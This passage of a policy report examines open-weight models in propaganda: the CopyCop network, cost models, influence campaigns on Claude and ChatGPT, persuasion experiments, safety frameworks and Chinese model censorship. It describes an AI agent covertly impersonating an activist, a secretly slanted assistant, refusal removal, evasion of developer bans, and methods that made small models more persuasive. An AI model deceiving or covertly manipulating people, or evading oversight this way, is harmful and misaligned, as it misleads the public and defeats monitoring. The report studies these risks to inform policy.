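Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a much larger operation. By September 2025 its analysts had found at least 200 new sites, on top of 94 that targeted Germany's election in February. At least 141 of the new sites posed as French media and 35 as American, and others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The analysts think John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service,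 and a Moscow institute called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise.

They had several reasons to think that CopyCop now runs its own models:

- The Washington Post and the US Treasury had reported that the GRU helped pay for Dougan's AI servers.
- In March 2025 a web address tied to Dougan showed a login page for Open WebUI, a program that people use to chat with models on their own servers. A script visible in Dougan's interview with French television called Ollama, a program that runs downloaded models.
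- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia. He mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on.
- An article on one of the sites included the model's own remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023.

Together these clues make it very likely that CopyCop uses a self-hosted model without the usual refusals. They are weaker evidence of which model it uses. The analysts named two modified versions of Llama 3, each with eight billion parameters, largely because these were the most popular uncensored ones and their knowledge cutoffs were about right. But the cutoff dates that models give are often wrong, and the report is inconsistent about whether the model is based on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

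Recorded Future found only "marginal improvements" in CopyCop's methods, even though the network had many more sites. CopyCop mostly uses the model to rewrite real news so that the sites look busy. Only six of the 35 American sites had carried CopyCop's own false stories or attracted a mention on social media. The false stories are typically forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with supposed whistleblowers. The Moscow institute probably prepares most of them, and a circle of pro-Russian influencers spreads them.

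These stories do reach people. Analysts often rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and was published by the Brookings Institution. In category one, material stays within a single community on one platform. By category three it has spread to real users on several platforms, by category four the news media carry it, and in category five celebrities repeat it. In category six it has led to a change in policy or a call for violence. CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four and have reached five. But this reach shouldn't be credited to Llama, since the yacht story spread when the operators were still using GPT-3, and people shared the invented scandal rather than the rewritten news around it.

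Running its own model has also caused problems for CopyCop. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. The operators struggled to get articles in the structured format they wanted, and one site published a model response requesting clearer instructions. Mistakes like these help analysts identify the network, but they may become rarer because the open models of late 2026 are far more capable than an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024.

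Compared with GPT-3, open weights seem to have increased CopyCop's independence more than its output. No American company can cut off its access to the model, and Dougan can fine-tune the model on Russian state news without permission.

### What a usable post costs

The value of that independence depends on how much it costs a propagandist when a closed model's developer shuts down their accounts. Musser (2023) estimated this cost for short social media posts in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*.

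A writer who earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. With a language model, the same person reviews drafts instead of writing, which is α times faster. Each draft also costs a small amount, IC, in computing. If a share p of the drafts are usable, perhaps after a light edit, the cost of one usable post is

(w/(αL) + IC) / p

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports on Russian propaganda outfits. For α he used a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers. At the midpoints of his ranges ($5.47, 15 posts, six times faster and about one cent of computing), a human-written post costs 36 cents, and a draft costs 7 cents to generate and review. The cost of a usable post then depends on how many drafts the reviewer has to throw away:

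| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with a human writer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 cents | 94% more |
| 25% | 28 cents | 22% less |
| 50% | 14 cents | 61% less |
| 75% | 9 cents | 74% less |
| 100% | 7 cents | 81% less |

At these midpoints, using the model saves money once about 19% of its drafts are usable. Musser also tested 10,000 random combinations of values from the full ranges, and the average threshold was 25%. With 75% of drafts usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save $3 million on average, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

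If the model is closed, its developer can ban propagandists when it catches them. Musser assumes that each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, mostly to set up a new account. If the only alternative is human writers, the developer can add up to 27 cents to the cost of each post, or $2.7 million over ten million posts, before the propagandist gives up on the model.

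An open model limits how much monitoring can cost the propagandist, even if it is somewhat worse than the closed model. If it is 90% as reliable, so that 67.5% of its drafts are usable rather than 75%, a usable post costs about 10.5 cents. The propagandist will switch to it once bans add more than about one cent per post to the cost of the closed model. Monitoring can therefore add at most about $105,000 to the cost of the whole campaign, and catching more misuse after the switch adds nothing. In Musser's simulations, which use the full ranges, the maximum is about $3.5 million without an open model and under $250,000 with one that is 90% as good.

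One adequate open model is enough to have this effect, so the first one helped propagandists much more than later ones of similar quality. They probably would not have built it themselves. Musser estimates that training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts. Fine-tuning an existing open model for $600 could pay off after roughly 130,000 posts, if the alternative was an equally good closed model whose developer caught one output in a thousand. This supports Harris's point that publishing weights gives propagandists something they could not easily make. It also suggests that withholding the next model would do little to make ordinary propaganda text more expensive.

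Kapoor and colleagues object that Musser left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining fake profiles and evading moderators, which they expect to exceed the cost of writing. Musser concedes that accounts often cost more than content. His estimate of the cost of a ban may also be too low. It covers only the time needed to get back online, but a developer that spots one suspicious account may also uncover the whole network behind it and warn social media platforms.

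### Campaigns that use closed models

If cost were all that mattered, most large campaigns would by now have moved to open models. Many still use closed ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence campaigns that relied on Claude and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Also in August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described people in Russia who were using ChatGPT to promote a supposed research institute in Israel, the International Burke Institute. The two companies used the Breakout Scale to rate these campaigns:

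| Campaign | What the model produced | Reach | How the developer found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Most of the text for at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Category two | Anthropic's ongoing investigations into influence operations |
| Election platform in Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news, false dossiers | Category two | Anthropic's own detection |
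| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Category four | Tip from the investigators All Eyes on Wagner |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category three | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | Category one | Tip from OpenAI |
| International Burke Institute | Social media posts and replies | Low category three | OpenAI's inquiry into AI-generated posts |

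Reach in these cases depended much more on the channel than on the amount of text. The French agency's sites published thousands of articles that few people seem to have read. The Central African campaign had a radio station founded in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic found that most of the content it traced drew little or no genuine engagement, and that state media had the widest reach. This fits the argument that writing is not what holds propagandists back.

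The Burke Institute shows how small a model's part in a campaign can be. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT wrote promotional posts and comments, along with some German posts for a related Telegram channel, but not the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, gives ChatGPT a larger role, describing the operation as having used it "to build a credible-looking research institute". Most of the posts got few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

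The reports also suggest why monitoring does not drive everyone to open models. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Iranian operators, whose country Anthropic blocks, got in through VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Apparently they either found it easier to get around the controls than to set up their own model, or found Claude enough of an improvement to justify the effort. Musser had anticipated that propagandists might prefer whatever is easiest to adopt, even when it costs more. Other operators keep turning up on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, that used it to campaign against American data centres.

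Refusals made some difference. The operator of the Central African campaign asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. An uncensored open model would probably have complied with both requests. A human propagandist could have written the same material, but refusals may matter more for a false accusation that could get someone arrested than for one of thousands of rewritten news stories.

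### Could AI agents build an audience too?

If distribution is the main obstacle, a model that only writes is of limited help to a propagandist. But models can now act as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A 2026 article in the journal *Science* warned of "malicious AI swarms", groups of agents that work together to manipulate opinion. Such a group could open accounts, talk to people, learn what they respond to and gradually build a following. In the $100,000 campaign described earlier, free writing would save at most $10,000. If agents halved the cost of everything else, they would save another $45,000.

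Anthropic's cases contain parts of such a system. The Malaysian platform's software made its fake accounts behave like real users for a while before using them, and renewed their cookies and internet addresses to avoid detection. The platform's own dashboard showed millions of likes and views, but it counted activity by the fake accounts, and Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread among real communities.

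A campaign linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, came closer to reaching people through conversation. Its operators used a Claude-based agent to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. Because it had taken over existing relationships, it did not have to win the contacts' trust. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic put the campaign in category two.

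So agents can already handle much of the distribution, but none of these campaigns built a large audience of real people from nothing. That may change as agents improve, and open weights would then matter more for distribution than they do for writing. Anthropic could stop these agents by closing their operators' accounts, but nobody could do that to agents running on a downloaded model, and the best open models are only about three months behind the best closed ones. Social networks would still have a chance to catch the fake accounts, since agents have to post where people will see the posts.

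### What the reports leave out

The reports on live campaigns document that propagandists used a model, how much they produced with it and, less reliably, how many people saw the output. None measures whether anyone changed their mind. The experiment by Wack and colleagues comes closest, but its participants read the articles because researchers asked them to.

Low reach is also hard to interpret when the developer stepped in early. Anthropic banned the French agency before its sites had built an audience, so nobody knows how many people they would have reached with another year. CopyCop, which no developer could interrupt, has reached more people than most of the campaigns on Claude. But it also has the backing of an intelligence service and an established circle of influencers, so it is unclear how much its choice of model contributed.

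Reports are also much more likely to cover closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI can read suspicious requests on their own servers, and both publish some of what they find. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample even of misuse of Claude. Developers have no such records for self-hosted models. CopyCop was discovered because it left its model's stray remarks in published articles, the Treasury traced its funding, and Dougan talked about his methods in public. A quieter operator who proofread the articles might never appear in a report. The large number of known campaigns on Claude and ChatGPT therefore does not show that propagandists prefer closed models.

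This loss of visibility may be a more serious harm from open weights than cheaper text. After OpenAI shared what it knew about the Burke Institute, Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram and reported that the operators had tried to plant papers by invented authors on real research sites. Brandt, who used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wants AI companies to publish reports like these regularly, as social media companies already do. Companies that host open models could report on customers who rent their servers, but not on an operation like CopyCop that runs its own.

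## How persuasive a modified open model can be, and who tests for it

Most known campaigns used language models to write articles and posts rather than to hold the one-to-one conversations that most worried Narayanan and Kapoor. If such conversations do change minds, the decision to release an open model depends partly on how persuasive someone could make it and whether the developer would find this out before release.

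### An experiment with 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of the subject, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them chat about politics with one of 19 language models. Some were closed, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and others were open, from the Qwen and Llama families.

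Each conversation dealt with one of 707 issues, including immigration and housing, and the issues covered both left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

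The persuasive effect is the average final rating of these participants minus that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 9 points means that participants ended up, on average, 9 points closer to the model's side of the 100-point scale than the control group did, not that 9 people in 100 switched sides.

Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. When the researchers contacted GPT-4o's participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

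Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training compute associated with an extra 1.6 points. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI's changes to the later stages of training mattered more than size.

The instructions given to a model also changed how persuasive it was. When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, the average effect was 8.3 points. Telling it to present plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as drawing out a person's own views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added less than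 half a point. This suggests that tailoring messages to each reader, which Harris worried propagandists would do, adds little to what a model can already do with a good supply of facts.

### Training a small open model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make two of Meta's open models more persuasive. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion parameters and is small enough to run on a good laptop, while Llama 3.1 405B is about fifty times larger. In one method, they trained the Llama model to imitate earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. In the other, they trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and showed the participant only that reply.

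Imitation made no clear difference. Choosing among drafts added 2.3 points on average across the two Llama models. It raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, so that model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but less persuasive than the March 2025 version, which scored 11.8. Closed models gained only about 0.6 points on average from the same method, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing to matter much.

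In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), Hackenburg said that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. That claim is a little stronger than the experiment supports. Fine-tuning on successful conversations failed, but a method that left the Llama model's weights unchanged and used a second model to choose the replies worked. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's own service. A propagandist could presumably build a substitute from an open model, but the experiment did not test how well that would work. They would also need records of many thousands of conversations in which someone had measured the change in opinion, which may be harder to get than the hardware.

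Fine-tuning alone may sometimes be enough to make an open model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training on persuasive arguments made a version of Llama 3.1 8B more persuasive than the same model without it, by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). The study was small, though, and used fixed texts instead of conversation. GPT-4's texts also did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger experiments and is a reason to be cautious about the comparison.

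### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

What the most persuasive models had in common was that they made a lot of claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access rate 466,769 of these claims for accuracy, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate:

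| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among drafts (both Llama models) | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 points lower |
| Imitating successful conversations (both Llama models) | No clear change | 4.9 points higher |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 points higher | 12.5 points lower |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

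The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be the most persuasive, given the model, its instructions and its training. These moved people by 15.9 points on average. They contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, so a participant encountered six or seven inaccurate claims in a few minutes, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to be the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that makes many claims quickly runs out of accurate ones. Whatever the cause, the inaccuracy is a separate harm to public knowledge, because someone who talks to a persuasive chatbot about a reasonable policy may come away with several false beliefs about it.

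### Why a limit on size would miss the risk

Harris's threshold of ten billion parameters is one such limit. The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 8B is below both limits, with eight billion parameters and about 7.5 × 10²³ training operations, a thirteenth of the EU figure. A regulator who relied on either limit would examine Llama 3.1 405B and ignore the 8B model, even though the 8B model, with some help, can match a leading closed model of 2024.

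The same result weakens the case for withholding new models. A propagandist who wants a small model to train already has Llama 3.1 8B, so another of similar quality adds little risk. A new release would add more risk if the model were much more persuasive before any further training, or much easier to train to persuade.

Propagandists may not need an open model for ordinary political argument. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to argue about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first of their two experiments, with almost 13,000 participants, the models complied in every conversation. Developers have little reason to make a model refuse, because arguing about the minimum wage is a normal part of democracy. Open weights would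 matter more for requests that closed models do refuse, such as smearing a real person. None of these experiments measured how persuasive models are when they carry out such requests.

### What the 2026 experiments added

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a real campaign advert, a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Talking to a chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. Part of the difference may come from chatbots holding people's attention for longer. The experiment confirmed that models are persuasive, but not that using facts is the best method. Telling the models to use facts made no clear difference overall, though it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

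In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared closed models with people who are good at arguing, including 56 competitive debaters. The debaters, four of them former world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still shifted people's views 4.6 points more. Speed and length seem to explain the gap. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made a model write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

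An openly artificial chatbot can reply with 300 words in a second, but a covert propaganda account posing as a local nurse would reveal that it was automated if it did the same. Replying at a human pace and length, it would lose the advantage that models have over champion debaters. It would still argue about as well as one, though, and its operator could run thousands of copies.

Persuading people to act is also different from changing their opinions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models asked British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying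 facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A propagandist could therefore use a chatbot to mobilise existing supporters without changing anyone's mind, and a test that measured only opinions would not detect this.

All of these participants were in paid studies in which a researcher had arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in conversations that nobody had arranged. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular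 government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users had the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, some of these other users had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction would shift the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation by 21.

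The hidden arguments had little effect partly because they were rare. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics. But even users who did encounter the arguments barely changed their minds. A passing mention is probably much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

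One of the two models behind the assistant was DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model. In a separate survey experiment, a single conversation with DeepSeek moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5. The open model could therefore persuade people once they were discussing the subject, and the near-zero result reflects how people use assistants more than which model they use.

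The result is reassuring about an assistant with a concealed slant on one issue, but less so about other uses of a modified model. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, and they note that training it for persuasion could have a larger effect. They also did not test an agent that contacts people on a messaging app while posing as someone they know, as the agent that imitated an Iranian activist did.

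### From percentage points to votes

Suppose a campaign modifies an open model to argue for one side of a local ballot in a town with 100,000 voters. If every voter had one full conversation with it, and the 21-point effect held, the campaign would gain 21,000 votes.

Very few voters would have that conversation. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, in which only 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. This is a share of conversations, and the share of people is probably higher because each person has many conversations. So suppose that the campaign does well and gets 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot. Suppose also that 40% of the effect survives until polling day a month later, roughly as it did with GPT-4o. The gain is then

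100,000 × 0.05 × 0.21 × 0.4 = 420 votes

If only 0.5% of voters talk to the chatbot, the figure is 42. Even these figures are probably too high, because few people have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues or in prominent elections. An opposing campaign could also run its own chatbot. Still, a few hundred votes can decide a local ballot.

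Now suppose that a third of the town already uses one popular assistant, and the company behind it secretly favours one side. A shift of 1 percentage point among those users would be worth about 330 votes, though the true effect could be zero. The company would get a result similar to the propagandist's with far weaker persuasion because it already has an audience. For ordinary politics, a dominant closed provider could therefore be as great a danger as a propagandist with a well-trained open model, which supports the case for having many providers.

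### Which frameworks cover manipulation

Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it follows for testing models before release. It reserved the most serious risk level for models that could persuade "almost anyone" to act against their own beliefs or interests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk, so a high score for persuasion could in principle have stopped a release.

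OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, and that persuasion does not meet the definition. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

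OpenAI's alternatives make sense for ChatGPT but do much less for an open-weight model, because they rely on monitoring and on behaviour that someone modifying the model can train away. The company released gpt-oss four months after making the change.

OpenAI's framework may soon change again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way because of a model's skill at cyberattacks, not persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update.

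Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Before launching such a model, Google has to review the evidence that it has reduced the risk. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps the category and adds lower warning levels for some risks. The company told Axios in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that it had developed new tests for manipulation, some with human participants. The threshold is high, though, and a model that shifts opinions by 9 points in a survey might well fall below it.

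The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for this risk, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code focuses particularly on persuasion over several exchanges when people cannot tell that it is happening. But signing is voluntary, and each developer sets its own limit for acceptable risk. The chapter also applies only to models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act, so a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B would normally fall outside it.

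In China, Shanghai AI Lab and the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0. Its "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and its "yellow lines" serve as early warnings. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for developers who publish weights and recommends that they set their warning levels lower, since they cannot add safeguards or restrict access later.

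The Chinese guidance applies to open models whose abilities in risky areas approach the best available. This suits persuasion better than a limit on computing, because it could cover a small model that argues as well as a large one, if somebody measures that ability. But Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because those models are expensive to run and fine-tune. This is less reassuring for persuasion, because an eight-billion-parameter model may be good enough.

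### The gpt-oss tests and a version for persuasion

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried malicious fine-tuning on it in biology and hacking. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI accepted that publishing the weights could add to biological risk, but did not consider the increase substantial. It did not run an equivalent test for persuasion, which it had already stopped tracking.

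Such a test is feasible, since academics and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, have already carried out most of its parts. It would need to measure the following:

- The persuasive effect of the model before and after an expert team has spent a realistic budget on improving it. Casper and colleagues argue that open models need testing after tampering, and Llama 3.1 8B gained about half its original effect again.
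- The same effect for the best open model already available, a closed model and a human campaigner. Without these comparisons, the test could not show what the release would add.
- Whether the model will make false accusations or argue for dangerous falsehoods, such as invented vaccine injuries, and how much work it takes to remove its refusals. Arguments about the minimum wage reveal little about this.
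- The number of false claims in each conversation, as well as the change in opinion.
- What participants do afterwards, and what they still believe a month later.
- How well the model persuades when it has to write like a person, because that is how a covert campaign would use it.

The test would require thousands of volunteers. In the contest with debaters, each human group held about 1,000 conversations, so comparisons between a group and the models had a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a gain as large as Llama 3.1 8B's, but not to rank two models that differ by a point.

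Developers would learn little, even from a well-run test, about how many people a propagandist could draw into conversation. In the example, that number made the difference between 21,000 votes and 42. Developers could estimate it from field experiments like the one by Velez and colleagues, but those take months, and the number depends more on social networks and messaging apps than on the model.

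A low score on a persuasion test would not prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. One reason is that someone may find a better way to train the model to persuade after its release. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method probably understates what is possible.

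## Censorship, bias and planted falsehoods in open models

Several widely used open models repeat the Chinese government's positions on subjects such as Taiwan, even when they run on a private computer that the developer cannot reach. These positions can affect people even when no one is trying to persuade them. For example, a pupil who asks a homework assistant an ordinary question may get an answer that repeats them, from a model the pupil has never heard of.

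More people are likely to get their information from language models. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, notes that AI companies could replace Google as where much of the world looks things up, and Stanford HAI calls Chinese open models unavoidable in the global market. Products do not always make clear which model they use. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company Cursor drew criticism in March for building its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. A slant on Taiwan hardly matters in a coding tool, but it would in a history app. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few open models, one flaw can make them all fail in the same way. But openness may make such flaws easier to find and fix.

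### How often Chinese models censor

Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. A government agency audits companies' models and can fine companies or shut them down.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed article from 2026, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. They took the questions from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Wikipedia pages it had blocked, and reports by Human Rights Watch. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, 60%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the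 American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If training on already censored text fully explained the Chinese models' refusals, the language of the question should matter more than the developer's country. The two groups also behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu think regulation is probably an important cause, though they stress that their study cannot prove it.

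The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, used a different measure. It counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model repeated when answering 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations (Daily Security Review, *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American ones did. According to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), DeepSeek V3.1 repeated 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models repeated 2% to 3%.

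In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions. The model repeated about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones because the questions changed, but DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese on the new test. China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, had already cited data showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release yet.

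CAISI is not a neutral party. The US commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". All the questions were about China, so the test could not show whether American models repeat American official positions. But Pan and Xu also found a large gap, using different questions and a different measure.

CAISI has published less on censorship since then. Neither its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports any results on it. Evidence on newer models is narrower. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) cites a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty in which Kimi K3 passed all ten opening questions when they were in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, but only one when they were in the Simplified characters used in mainland China.

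Counting refusals also misses some of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright, but its final answers could leave out points from its written reasoning, particularly about the Chinese government or collective action. In an Estonian test described in *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, DeepSeek answered a question about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha with a vague reference to international concern and added that China had always supported peace. Most people would notice a refusal and could look elsewhere, but they are less likely to notice an omission.

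### What is in the weights and what is in the filters

A developer can train a model to avoid a subject, which changes the weights, or run separate software on its servers to block certain questions and answers. People who download a model do not get the server's filters. Pan and Xu used the models through programming interfaces, so the rates they measured may partly reflect filtering. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, so the slant it measured was in the weights.

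Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, examined DeepSeek's R1 more closely. They collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. In 97% of cases, R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China instead of an open refusal. The researchers then translated the questions into other languages and also put the English versions to other models:

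| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 questions it censored |
|---|---|
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, English | 0.15% to 0.3% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B, English | 0.1% (clear refusals only) |

The researchers chose these questions because R1 censored them in English, so the table exaggerates the contrast with other models and does not measure how often R1 censors in general. The Chinese models in the table still vary widely, even those from the same company.

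QwQ-32B censored much more on its official website than on the researchers' computers. Downloading that model therefore avoids most of its censorship, but downloading R1 does not. If her laptop were powerful enough, Gladstein's dissident could question R1 on it and still get a stock statement about Taiwan.

R1's censorship also depended on the task. The model summarised and translated politically sensitive articles without any sign of censorship. A newspaper could probably have used it to translate a banned Chinese essay, even though a reader who asked it about the same events might have learned nothing.

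### R1 1776 and the attempt to correct a model

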